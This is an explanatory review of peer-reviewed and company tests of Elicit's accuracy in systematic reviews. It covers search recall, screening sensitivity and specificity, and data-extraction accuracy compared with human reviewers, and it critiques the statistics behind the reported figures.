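# Peer-reviewed tests of Elicit's accuracy in systematic reviews

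## What Elicit does and how its accuracy is measured

Elicit is an AI research assistant that finds academic papers on a user's research question, judges which of them fit the user's criteria, and copies facts from them into a table. Ought, a nonprofit machine-learning lab, built the first versions, and a separate for-profit company now develops and sells the product. One of Elicit's main uses is in systematic reviews, which try to find, select and combine all the research on a question using a stated, repeatable method. Organizations that write medical guidelines rely on these reviews, which traditionally take six to eighteen months.

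Independent tests have so far had mixed results on whether Elicit does this work as accurately as people. When Elicit did the searching, it missed most of the relevant studies. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) found that it caught 39.5% of them on average across four reviews. When researchers gave it the papers and asked only for data, it did nearly as well as people in several comparisons.

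### The stages of a systematic review

Reviewers start with a question and a list of inclusion criteria. In medicine, the criteria usually name a population, an intervention, a comparison and some outcomes. The reviewers search several databases broadly to avoid missing relevant papers, so they also find many irrelevant ones. They read the titles and abstracts and exclude papers that plainly don't fit the criteria (title and abstract screening). They then read the remaining papers in full and apply the criteria again (full-text screening). Finally, they copy defined facts, such as sample size, dose or outcome, from each included paper into a table (data extraction). The review's conclusions rest on that table.

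Gawelczyk, Chycki and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, went through these stages on a small scale, using Elicit to supplement their database searches. They screened 190 titles and abstracts, read 49 papers in full and kept 13 studies. Reviewers often keep a much smaller share of the records they screen. For one of the reviews that Lau and Golder used, on breast reconstruction, reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful health reviews, screened 6,308 records and kept 41 publications.

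Two people normally screen papers and extract data separately, then compare their answers, because one person's mistakes would probably go unnoticed. If one reader discards a relevant abstract and the other keeps it, someone has to settle the disagreement. Suppose each reader overlooks one relevant paper in ten, and a paper goes forward if either of them keeps it. If their mistakes are independent, the pair loses only one in a hundred. In practice the gain is smaller, since a badly written abstract tends to mislead both. Gawelczyk and colleagues worked this way and called in a third reviewer when the first two could not agree. The pair's kappa at the first screen was 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means that two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree.

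The arrangement doubles the labour, which is much of the appeal of software that might take one of the two seats.

### Elicit's workflow in early 2025

Elicit launched its Systematic Review workflow on 20 February 2025. Lau and Golder entered their first question four days later, using the Pro subscription. Their account and the company's together give a fairly full description of how the workflow worked.

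Elicit compared the user's question with the more than 126 million papers in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, by meaning rather than by shared words. According to Elicit, a neural network represents texts as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The system selected the papers closest to the question, a second model scored them for relevance, and the top 500 went on to the next stage.

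In a traditional database search, the reviewer joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT, and the database returns every matching record, however many there are. Anyone can run the same search again. A search by meaning ranks the whole corpus, with no natural cutoff, so someone has to decide how many results to keep. In early 2025, Elicit kept the top 500.

Elicit then proposed screening criteria, which the user could edit. Lau and Golder rewrote some of them to match the criteria of the original reviews. Editing the criteria did not change which 500 papers Elicit screened, so the user could not recover a relevant study ranked 501st. Elicit checked each paper against every criterion, gave its reasons, and combined the results into a score that gave more weight to the more important criteria. It also set the cut-off score for inclusion automatically, but the user could overrule any individual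 decision.

For extraction, Elicit suggested table columns, which the user could change, and filled them in for each paper. It gave a supporting quote from the paper and an explanation with each answer, so that a person could check it without rereading the whole paper. Shahid Ahmad, of Elicit's growth team, told users in an undated email that Elicit answered from the full text where it was openly available and otherwise from the abstract alone. Abstracts often omit details such as the dose or the dropout rate, so a user who wanted these from a paywalled paper had to upload the PDF.

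In its launch post, the company advised users preparing reviews for publication or for regulators to run traditional keyword searches, import the results, and add Elicit's search as a check for missed papers. Testing Elicit's search alone therefore means testing a use the company advised against. Such a test is still fair, because the company also promised in that post time savings of up to 80% "without compromising on accuracy", and a hurried reader could easily take that to cover the search.

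### Changes since the early tests

The 2026 product differs from this in several ways, some added in late 2025. Elicit's *Introducing Keyword Search* (2025) announced traditional searches of PubMed (the main free index of medical papers), the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and Elicit's own collection. The final report now includes the exact search string so that others can repeat the search. Lau and Golder had objected that this was impossible with the version they tested. Earlier versions worked from text, but since December 2025 Elicit can also read figures, including survival curves and heatmaps (Elicit, 2025).

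In May 2026, Elicit raised its limit to 40,000 papers per review. It also began recording a reason for every exclusion and added a procedure for two reviewers to screen independently. In the same announcement, the company acknowledged that search by meaning remains less transparent and less reproducible than keyword search, and it now suggests running both.

These features depend on the subscription plan. Elicit caps a review at 5,000 papers on its Pro plan, 20,000 on Scale and 40,000 on Enterprise. It does not read figures for Pro users, and only Enterprise users get the two-reviewer procedure. The screening rule also seems to have changed. The early version weighed all the criteria together, but according to the company's current instructions, a paper fails if it misses any one criterion. A stricter rule could easily change how many relevant papers pass screening, even with the same language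 model.

### Sensitivity, precision and specificity

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 50 are relevant. A screening tool keeps 100 records, of which 40 are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool keeps | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Tool rejects | 10 | 4,890 | 4,900 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

Suppose a tool screens 5,000 studies, 50 of which are relevant, and keeps 100, 40 of which are relevant. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of relevant studies that the tool keeps (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of the studies it keeps that are relevant (40 of 100, or 40%). Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that it rejects (4,890 of 4,950, or 98.8%).

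The percentage of correct decisions is close to useless here. This tool decided correctly on 4,930 of 5,000 records, or 98.6%, but a tool that rejected every record would score 99% and find no relevant studies. Specificity can also make a tool look better than it is, for the same reason. With 95% specificity, a tool would let through about 248 irrelevant records from this set, roughly five for every relevant study in it.

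Lau and Golder put the minimum sensitivity for a systematic review search at 90%. The figure is a convention, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A paper the tool wrongly keeps wastes a few minutes of someone's reading time, whereas a study it wrongly rejects is lost from the review, usually without anyone finding out. At 80% sensitivity, the reviewers in the example lose ten studies. These losses probably aren't random, because studies with unusual terminology or vague abstracts are more likely to be missed. If those studies also tend to have different results, the review's answer will be wrong, rather than just less certain as it would be with random losses. Reviewers therefore accept very low precision. The breast reconstruction team, for example, read about 154 records for each publication they kept.

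A sensitivity figure also means little unless the reader knows which stages it covers. If a search finds 60% of the relevant studies and screening keeps 90% of those, the whole process has found 54%, but 90% is still an accurate figure for screening alone. When Elicit tested its own screening in March 2025, it used sets of papers it had already assembled, so the test did not measure how well it searched. Lau and Golder had Elicit both search and screen, then counted the studies that remained. Precision comparisons can mislead in a similar way, because the results of a database search always look less precise before screening than after it.

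### Human errors and a changing product

All of these measures need a reference standard, a list of right answers, which in tests of Elicit comes from people. People miss studies, so if Elicit finds an eligible paper that the original reviewers overlooked, a simple comparison counts it as an error. Lau and Golder guarded against this by sending the extra studies Elicit found to the original reviews' authors, and eleven of them, spread over all four reviews, were eligible. Nobody knows how many eligible studies both Elicit and the reviewers missed. Any such study would lower the true sensitivity of both, so the published figures are best read as upper limits.

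Extraction has the same problem. Elicit quotes a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which found that an AI tool had correctly listed all the countries in a paper when a human extractor had missed some. Elicit advises anyone testing the product to check who is right whenever it disagrees with a human reviewer. This is good advice, but it can only raise Elicit's score, because every disagreement counts against Elicit before the check. Checking only disagreements also misses mistakes that the human and Elicit both made, because those look like agreement. A fairer test would also recheck a sample of the answers on which they agreed, using a judge who doesn't know which answers came from Elicit.

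The other difficulty is that Elicit's output changes over time. The company warns users that the same question may get a different answer on another day, partly because it keeps updating the product and partly because language models have some randomness in them. In one undated email, Elicit announced that a few weeks' work had reduced errors in its standard extraction columns by 37%. If so, a test that found a 10% error rate before the update would have found about 6% after it. Elicit can also change faster than journals publish. Lau and Golder ran their searches in February and March 2025 and published in late September, and Elicit added keyword search the following month. Each result therefore applies to a particular date and subscription plan, and a careful paper gives both. A newer version may well do better, but measuring the improvement requires a new test.

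Some papers are unclear about which language model they tested. Lau and Golder name GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and cite Kung (2023), but that librarian's product review, *Elicit*, names no model. Elicit did use GPT-3 in the past, since Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022) lists several GPT-3 models and a smaller model called T5 in a version that searched by keyword and returned eight papers. By 2025, naming GPT-3 was almost certainly out of date. Later users have reported GPT-4 and Claude, Anthropic's model family. Elicit's own statements support the reports of Claude. In late November 2025 Jungwon Byun, its cofounder and chief operating officer, told users that the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans now ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and that everyone else would get it later. Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the previous best model for writing reports. GPT-4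 is plausible for the years in between, but the only evidence is users' reports. There may also be no single model to name, since Elicit describes combining several to reduce errors.

The mix-up over GPT-3 affects one step in Lau and Golder's design. They chose reviews that were recent relative to GPT-3's training period, so that the answers would not be in the model's training data. A newer model would have had later training data, which weakens the safeguard. This probably doesn't undermine their main finding that Elicit found few of the studies, because a model trained on the answers should have found more.

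## Tests of finding and screening studies

Researchers have published two detailed tests of Elicit's search against finished reviews. In both tests, run in 2023 and 2025, the search missed most of the relevant studies. Elicit has done better at screening papers that people supplied. The company now reports 95% recall for the search as well, but no independent team seems to have checked that figure.

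### Searches in 2023 and 2025

Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*, compared Elicit with an umbrella review (a review of systematic reviews) of whether smart homes help older people keep living at home. In April 2023 they put the review's question to Elicit, limited the results to systematic reviews from 2005 to 2021, and applied the original inclusion criteria by hand. Elicit found 3 of the umbrella review's 17 studies (17.6%), as well as three eligible reviews that the original team had missed.

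The team ran the same search three times to test whether the results were repeatable. Elicit returned 246, 169 and 172 papers, or 241 in total after the team removed duplicates. The second and third runs each missed at least 69 of the 241. These counts may be inaccurate because they come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI that contradicts itself on another number. It is still clear that the results varied between runs, because Klerings's *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche*, a 2025 overview of AI search tests, also notes that the same prompt gave different results.

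Lau and Golder tested Elicit on four published reviews. One was an umbrella review of the harms of vaping in people under 25, and another was a scoping review (a survey of what evidence exists) on the cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes in the UK. Golder had worked on both. The other two were Cochrane reviews, on vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment and on breast reconstruction. Lau and Golder turned each review into a single question for Elicit, which then searched for studies and screened them. In the table, "original" means the database searches behind the published review.

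| Review | Papers Elicit kept | Eligible | Elicit's sensitivity | Original sensitivity | Elicit's precision | Original precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 38 | 16 | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 14.7% |
| Physical activity | 30 | 13 | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 1.03% |
| Fertility treatment | 78 | 36 | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.65% |
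| Mean | | | 39.5% | 94.5% | 41.8% | 7.55% |

The 94.5% for the original searches is somewhat circular, because the list of relevant studies consisted of those in the original reviews plus the eleven that Elicit added. The original searches could therefore miss only those eleven. Klerings cites a lower median recall of 88% for search strategies written by people, with a range from 65% to 100%. Elicit's 39.5% is still far below that, but it is in line with the studies that Klerings collected, in which average recall for Elicit and Consensus, a rival academic search engine, ranged from 19.6% to 43.5%.

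Six of the eleven extra papers were missing from the main databases that the original teams had searched. Four of these were fertility trials that were in neither MEDLINE nor Embase, the two largest medical indexes. A seventh paper, on physical activity, was in one of the databases, but the team's filter for economic studies had removed it. Elicit can find papers that the databases lack, which is a good reason to run it alongside a database search.

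Lau and Golder suggest that Elicit did best on the fertility review because drug reviews have clear-cut criteria, and worst on the two public health reviews because their criteria are vaguer. That may be right, but four reviews are too few to establish it, and the breast reconstruction review also had fairly definite criteria.

### Losses at each stage

The sensitivity figures reflect studies missed in both searching and screening. Lau and Golder count the two kinds of loss separately for each review but don't total them across reviews. The totals and percentages here are calculated from their counts.

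| Review | Papers in original review | Among Elicit's 500 | Kept after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 56 | 25 | 14 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 23 | 12 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 195 | 104 | 70 |

Elicit never retrieved 91 of the 195 papers, and it screened out another 34. It therefore retrieved 53% of the papers and kept 67% of those after screening, which left 36% overall. The 36% is lower than the mean sensitivity of 39.5% mainly because it leaves out the eleven extra papers. Perfect screening would have raised the 36% only to 53%, and a perfect search followed by the same screening would have raised it to about 67%.

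The split also changes the comparison with 2023. The fairer comparison is between Bernard and colleagues' 17.6% and the 53% that Elicit retrieved before screening, because people did the screening in the earlier test. By that measure, the search improved a good deal in two years. Lau and Golder instead compare the 17.6% with their own results after Elicit's screening, and they find a modest improvement. Some of the larger gain may come from longer lists, because Elicit returned at most 246 papers in 2023 and 500 in 2025. The earlier figure also rests on only 17 studies, so finding two more would have raised it to 29%.

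Gaps in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searched, explain few of the missed papers. The index contained 76 of the 91 papers that Elicit failed to retrieve, including all 21 from the breast reconstruction review. Presumably most of those 76 ranked below 500th place. The wording of the questions may have contributed. For the physical activity review, Lau and Golder asked about interventions that UK local authorities could fund or provide, and few economic papers describe their subject that way. Even with good ranking, a single question is a poor substitute for the original team's search, which covered fifteen databases as well as websites and citations.

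At the screening stage, Elicit rejected many eligible papers because details were unclear, such as the age range in some vaping reviews, or the UK setting or publication year in some economic studies. Human screeners normally keep a paper if its abstract leaves them in doubt, then decide from the full text, whereas Elicit seems to have marked such papers down.

Elicit was too lenient in the physical activity review. Nine of the 30 papers it kept were published before 2015, although the criteria explicitly excluded them. A simple date filter would have removed these papers and raised precision from 43% to 62%.

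Elicit's scoring was also inconsistent. It retrieved one paper twice, with the same DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), and scored it 4.1 the first time and 4.8 the second. It excluded one copy and included the other. In the breast reconstruction review, where the cut-off was a score above 4.8, Elicit rejected an eligible paper that scored 4.8 but accepted several others with the same score. Rounding could explain this if Elicit displays both 4.76 and 4.84 as 4.8, but it can't explain the duplicate's different scores.

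### Precision before and after screening

Lau and Golder recommend Elicit for preliminary searches partly because its mean precision was 41.8%, against 7.55% for the database searches. But Elicit's figure is for results after screening, while the databases' figure is for results before screening.

They don't compare Elicit with the databases at the same stage, but their counts make this possible. Elicit's 500 papers for each topic included 27 known eligible ones for vaping (a precision of 5.4%), 24 for physical activity (4.8%), 40 for fertility (8.0%) and 24 for breast reconstruction (4.8%). The average precision is about 5.8%, so Elicit's search was on average no more precise than the database searches.

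The average doesn't show how much the reviews differed. The database searches were more precise for vaping and fertility, where the original teams had only a few hundred records to screen. Elicit's list was several times more precise for the other two, where the teams had 4,868 and 6,308 records. Even there, the comparison is biased in Elicit's favour, because its list stopped at 500 papers with about half the studies still missing. The last few studies take the most screening to find, and a search that stops early avoids that work.

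Of the papers Elicit kept, 41.8% were eligible. That is still useful to someone who wants a few relevant papers quickly, perhaps to estimate the cost of a review for a grant proposal.

### Screening papers that users supply

In its March 2025 screening test, Elicit assumed that users would bring papers they had found elsewhere. To get relevant papers, the company had a language model list studies included in each of 58 published systematic reviews. To get irrelevant ones, it put each review's question to Consensus and had a language model remove any results that looked too relevant. Elicit's screening kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. The company blamed half of the wrong rejections on badly generated criteria, and estimated that a user who corrected the criteria would keep about 96.4% of the relevant papers.

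The specificity of 62.8% is hard to interpret. Removing the papers that looked too relevant makes the task easier, because borderline papers are the difficult ones. But using papers from Consensus makes it harder, because they are all roughly on topic, whereas a database search also returns obviously irrelevant papers. If the specificity were the same on the 6,308 records for breast reconstruction, about 2,330 irrelevant papers would pass to the next stage.

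Lau and Golder tested the product within weeks of this and found almost the reverse. In their four reviews, Elicit's screening kept only 67% of the relevant papers it had retrieved but rejected about 94% of the rest (again calculated from their counts). The most likely explanation is that the two tests used criteria of different strictness. The company generated criteria from a one-line question, while Lau and Golder edited theirs to match the full criteria of the original reviews, so each paper had more criteria to meet. If so, the 93.6% reflects lenient criteria, and a reviewer who writes detailed ones can't count on matching it.

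The company's 2026 figures are better on both measures. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, compared the newer workflow with the published decisions in Cochrane reviews. Four of the eight authors work for Pfizer and four for Elicit. To test abstract screening, they reconstructed MEDLINE searches for 108 reviews and had the workflow screen the results. It kept 96.9% of the relevant papers and rejected 92.5% of the irrelevant ones, and 70.1% of the papers it kept were relevant.

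That last figure depends on the share of papers that are relevant. The test set had 931 relevant papers and 5,162 irrelevant ones, so 15% were relevant. In real searches, the share is often far lower. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records and 1% are relevant. At the same rates, the tool would keep 97 of the 100 relevant records and about 743 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones, so its precision would be about 12%.

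The tool would still have some use, since a reviewer would have 840 papers to read instead of 10,000 and would lose three relevant ones. But a buyer who expected seven in ten of the kept papers to be relevant would find far fewer. Sensitivity and specificity might also change, because a larger, looser search would return different irrelevant papers from the ones tested.

Elicit compares its abstract screening with the 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity of pairs of human reviewers, and concludes that the tool alone approaches their accuracy. Tang and colleagues don't report having people screen the same abstracts, so the comparison is indirect. They also tested full-text screening on 377 open-access papers from 74 reviews. The workflow kept 99.5% of the eligible papers but also about 30% of the ineligible ones, so a person would still have to check the final list.

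*Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* (Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on artificial patient records, provides independent support for Elicit's screening. The team searched MEDLINE and Embase themselves and had 500 records left after removing duplicates. Elicit scored all 500, and three people screened them without seeing the scores. Elicit flagged 53 papers by scoring them above 4, a threshold the team had chosen, and the people picked 62, including all 53. After reading the 62 in full, the team found 37 eligible, all of which Elicit had flagged.

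Elicit did well in this test, which is close to the use the company recommends, but the test covered only one review. A tool that catches 92% of eligible studies on average would still catch all 37 about one time in twenty. Any eligible study that both Elicit and the human screeners rejected would also go uncounted. The screeners had already chosen everything that Elicit flagged, so Elicit would have added no studies as a second reviewer, though it would have saved the team from reading nine papers in full.

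### The 95% figure for search

When Elicit introduced its new workflow in May 2026, it said that a single search by meaning found 95% of the studies in 888 Cochrane reviews. Tang and colleagues, who report the same result in more detail, used each review's title as the query and checked for the 7,532 studies the reviews had included. Mean recall was 95.0%, and for most reviews Elicit found every included study.

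If that held for ordinary reviews, Elicit's search would have improved from inadequate to very good. Combining the search and abstract screening results gives about 92% of relevant studies passing both stages, compared with 36% in Lau and Golder's four reviews. In their two Cochrane reviews, which are the narrower comparison, the 2025 version retrieved 56 of 89 papers (63%).

Tang and colleagues don't say how many results each search could return. Recall means little without that number, because a search can find more of the relevant papers by returning more results. In July 2026, for example, Elicit tested its own search on 5,486 questions from BioASQ, a benchmark in which biomedical experts write questions and pick out papers sufficient to answer them. The search found 39.0% of those papers in its first 10 results, 60.3% in the first 50 and 70.8% in the first 200.

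Elicit beat the five other search systems at every length tested, which is good evidence that its ranking is competitive. But BioASQ questions aren't systematic reviews, and the experts did not try to list every relevant paper, so the 70.8% doesn't contradict the 95%. The lower figure does make it more important to know how many results the 95% covers, and that number is missing. Finding 95% of the studies in the first 500 results would be remarkable, while finding them among the 40,000 papers that a review can now hold would leave most of the selection to screening.

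Other features of the design probably made the task easier. Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a working DOI. This leaves out many older papers, reports and trial registry entries, which are often the hardest to find. The reviews also averaged only eight or nine studies with a working DOI, compared with 41 to 56 papers in each of Lau and Golder's four reviews. The mean gave every review equal weight, regardless of how many studies it included.

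Using titles as queries may have helped too. A Cochrane title usually names the treatment and the patients in a few plain words, which suits a search by meaning. This is a fair test, because someone starting a new review can write a similar query, but many questions outside medicine can't be put this simply. Tang and colleagues also don't mention restricting the test to recent reviews, as Lau and Golder did, so some of the reviews may have been in the models' training data.

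The independent evidence on search does not yet cover the 2026 version of Elicit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarizes a continually updated review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Across 18 studies of 22 AI search tools of various kinds, median recall was 17%, ranging from 0% to 97%. That review last looked for new studies in October 2025, the month Elicit added keyword search. Lau and Golder published the four questions they used, so anyone with a subscription could rerun them on the current version and count how many of the 195 papers it finds.

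## Tests of extracting data from papers

Elicit has done much better at copying facts from papers than at finding the papers. Three independent teams scored its answers as right or wrong and found 81% to 92% of them right. A fourth team used looser grades and found many incomplete answers.

Three of the four tests appeared in journals in 2025. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested Elicit and ChatGPT on papers from three health reviews. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) used randomized trials from a nursing database. *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) used studies of psychological factors in skin disease. The fourth test, *Using Elicit AI research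 assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), went outside medicine and drew on seven reviews in the environmental and life sciences. Lagisz and colleagues registered their plan before starting, but their paper was still an unreviewed preprint in July 2026.

| Study | Date tested | Sample | Scoring rule | Elicit's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | July 2024 | 30 papers, 90 extractions | Correct if at most one item is missing | 92% correct |
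| Bianchi and colleagues | August–September 2024 | 20 trials, 140 answers | Four grades, relative to a human summary | 50% equal or more, 46% partial, 4% deviating |
| Lagisz and colleagues | Before May 2025, repeated in June 2025 | 56 papers, 70 variables | Match with the human answer | 87%, then 82% |
| Hilkenmeier and colleagues | Before December 2025 | 43 studies, 602 data points | Match with a consensus answer | 81% (humans 87%) |

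### Study details and study results

Helms Andersen and colleagues took ten papers from each review. They asked each tool to extract the participants, the study design, and a review-specific variable tied to the review's main outcome. They compared the answers with data that two people had already extracted independently. Elicit scored 92% and ChatGPT about 90%. With only 90 extractions per tool, that gap could easily be due to chance.

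The team counted an extraction as correct even if it lacked one item, because a human partner could easily fill the gap. Elicit's answers were complete in 80 of the 90 cases (89%), and three more lacked one item. The team reports the resulting 92% as both precision and recall, but this "recall" is the share of all extractions judged correct. Under the team's definitions, only a blank answer was a false negative, and Elicit left nothing blank. The usual formula would therefore give a recall of 100%, which would be even less informative.

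Elicit got every study design right and scored 100% on participants under the one-missing-item rule. All seven failures were among the 30 extractions of review-specific data, where it scored 77%. A review's conclusions usually depend on these data. The same 30 extractions contained all four of Elicit's confabulations, which the team defines as output with no basis in the paper. Three involved invented values, and the fourth was a real value with the wrong label. The confabulation rate was 4% overall and 13% on review-specific data.

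Bianchi and colleagues compared Elicit's answers on seven variables with summaries from FIT-Nursing Care, a German-language information platform for nurses. Elicit gave more correct information than the summary in 29.3% of cases and the same information in 20.7%. In 45.7% it gave some of the information but left out important details, and in 4.3% its answer was different or wrong.

Overall, 4% of Elicit's answers were wrong and half were either incomplete or wrong, but these figures don't show how much its accuracy differed between variables. All 20 answers on study design earned the top grade, but every study in the sample was a randomized trial, so the question was easy. Without that variable, 53% of the answers were partial and 5% deviating. On the effects of the intervention, 19 of the 20 answers were partial.

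That last result may make Elicit look worse than it was. The summaries were free text, so a "missing" detail might just be one that a particular writer chose to include. The grading was also somewhat subjective. One person graded the answers and a second checked them, and the team added the "more" category only during peer review. Still, both teams found that Elicit was weaker on a study's results than on its basic design. Lagisz and colleagues can't confirm or refute this because they did not test extraction of the numbers needed to calculate effect sizes. Papers often give those numbers in tables and figures, which Elicit could not read on the subscription plan they tested.

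### Prompts that work on new papers

Elicit's accuracy also depends on how well the user describes each variable. For each of their seven reviews, Lagisz and colleagues used eight papers to develop prompts and a different eight to test them. A variable passed if Elicit got at least seven of the eight papers right, and the team allowed each variable up to five rounds of development. Of 90 variables, 70 passed, 30 of them in the first round. The 20 that never passed took up 100 of the 231 rounds.

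On the new papers, only 48 of the 70 variables (69%) passed again, meaning that Elicit was right on at least seven of the eight papers. The prompts for the other 22 were not necessarily unreliable, because much of the drop could be chance. Average accuracy on the new papers was about 87%, and if Elicit had that chance of being right for every variable on every paper, only about 72% of variables would be expected to pass. Eight papers are too few to tell a good prompt from a mediocre one, so a team preparing a large review should check its prompts on more.

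Some of Elicit's mistakes would surprise a human reader. During prompt development, it found funding statements reliably in only one of the six reviews where the team tried to extract them, although journals usually print these statements in a standard form. It often took a mention of ethics approval as evidence that the researchers had registered their study plan. It occasionally reported a conflict-of-interest statement in a paper that had none. Helms Andersen and colleagues could not have caught this last kind of error, because every question they asked had an answer in the paper.

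Writing the prompts had the side benefit of revealing that the original reviews often described their variables vaguely. The team had to work out what these descriptions meant before Elicit could use them. A new human extractor would presumably have had the same trouble.

### Repeating the same extraction

Lagisz and colleagues then repeated the test from other users' accounts, with the same papers and prompts. Elicit provided free access for this repeat but took no part in designing the study. The new values matched the old ones exactly in 476 of 536 cases (89%), and overall accuracy fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.6%. Nineteen answers changed from right to wrong, and 10 changed from wrong to right.

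The supporting quotes matched in 46% of cases and the written reasoning in 30%. Different quotes can support the same answer, since a paper may state its sample size in three places. But a second team can't expect to reproduce the record of how Elicit reached an answer, even when the answer is the same.

In May 2025, Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default on all plans. The researchers reran the test in June, and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. They compared the two figures as if they came from separate samples, which gave p = 0.053, just short of statistical significance. But both runs used the same papers and prompts. By their count, 60 answers went from right to wrong and 26 went from wrong to right. Chance alone would rarely produce that difference (p < 0.001 in a paired test).

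The team had tuned its prompts to the old mode, which put the new one at a disadvantage, so the new mode isn't necessarily worse in general. Anyone who has refined prompts probably needs to retest them after a major update.

### How accurate the human reviewers were

Hilkenmeier and colleagues scored Elicit and human reviewers on the same 602 data points against answers settled by consensus. Elicit got 81.4% right and the humans 86.7%. The team calls the difference "not statistically significant" but doesn't name the test in its abstract.

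The lack of a significant difference is puzzling for a sample of this size. The percentages correspond to about 490 correct answers for Elicit and 522 for the humans, and a simple comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01. A paired test suits the design better, because Elicit and the humans extracted the same data points, and it gives a p-value below 0.03 however their errors overlapped. Perhaps the team instead compared average accuracy across the 43 studies. That would be defensible, since errors within a paper tend to be correlated, and it could well give a larger p-value. The study's best estimate is still that Elicit was about five percentage points less accurate than the humans, and a non-significant difference is not evidence that they were equally accurate.

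The gap between Elicit and people was wider in the preprint by Lagisz and colleagues. Two people independently extracted data for 26 variables and disagreed on 4 of 208 values (1.9%). Elicit disagreed with the human reference on 22 of the 208 (10.6%). The people probably did so well because the variables were mostly simple questions about reporting, such as whether a paper included a conflict-of-interest statement.

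People make more mistakes on harder material. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) followed six reviews in progress and found errors in 11.0% of the data that people extracted without AI. The study tested Claude, not Elicit, but its human error rate is useful here because it comes from 9,341 data points and from judges who didn't know which method had produced each answer. Across the three studies, human error rates ranged from about 2% to 13%, so a claim that Elicit matches human reviewers is hard to interpret unless it specifies the task.

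### The company's figures

Elicit's own tests report accuracy of 94% to 99.4%. The lowest figure comes from March 2025, when the company tested 128 answers in its predefined columns, such as participant count and study design. A language model graded them using the correct answers and the full papers. The company had earlier found that this kind of grading agrees with manual checks 89% of the time. At that rate, the model and a human grader would disagree on about 14 of the 128 answers, more than the eight or so that the model marked wrong, so the true accuracy could easily be a few points higher or lower.

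The 99.4% comes from VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used Elicit to expand a review of educational interventions from 50 papers to 550. The firm checked Elicit's output against experts' manual extraction and counted 1,502 correct answers and 9 incorrect ones. Elicit doesn't explain in its post how the firm scored incomplete answers. If the firm counted them as correct, its 0.6% error rate is more comparable to the 4% that Bianchi and colleagues classed as deviating than to the 50% they classed as incomplete or wrong.

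In the 2026 comparison with Cochrane reviews, Tang and colleagues found an extraction accuracy of 95.6% on 319 tasks from 28 reviews. Elicit's headline for what appears to be the same evaluation gives 96% "across 994 Cochrane reviews", which presumably includes the reviews used to test searching and screening. The extraction questions covered methods, participants and interventions, but not results. Helms Andersen and colleagues also found very high accuracy on participants and study design, so the company's figure is plausible for the variables it covers, but these don't include the ones on which the independent teams found Elicit weakest.

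The company also cites work by Spillias and colleagues at CSIRO, who tested Elicit on 33 papers about fisheries management. According to Lagisz and colleagues, who discuss the published version, ten of the eleven questions called for open-text answers, and people graded the answers as poor, fair or good. Elicit did about as well as human extractors. In its summary, the company highlights a negligible rate of false negatives, meaning Elicit almost never missed information that was there. It doesn't mention the false-positive rate, which IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, puts at 27% in the preprint. If that second-hand figure is right, Elicit often supplied information where the human extractor had found none, which makes its low rate of misses less impressive.

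In a May 2026 post, Elicit cited a preprint of a randomized noninferiority trial, reporting that its hallucination rate of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The result is hard to assess because the company's post doesn't state the margin, who wrote or funded the study, or what the researchers randomized. A hallucination rate also excludes other errors, such as omissions. In the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, three of Elicit's seven failures were answers that omitted several items but invented nothing.

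### Elicit as second reviewer

Three of the four independent teams recommend much the same process, in which one person and Elicit extract the data separately and another person settles the disagreements. The fourth team, Bianchi and colleagues, recommends only that a person check Elicit's output.

Review teams already use Elicit both alongside human reviewers and to extract data that people then check. For *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026), eight reviewers divided the full texts among themselves, gave Elicit the same criteria and extraction form, and discussed the discrepancies. For the 2026 review *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, Elicit extracted the data and one of three people checked it.

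Helms Andersen and colleagues want the person to extract data first, to reduce the risk that confabulated data enter the review. They cite research suggesting that people aren't always rigorous when they only verify someone else's extraction. But when Gartlehner and colleagues had Claude extract first and a person check, this produced slightly fewer errors than human extraction alone (9.0% against 11.0%) and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a plan for testing such methods in Cochrane reviews.

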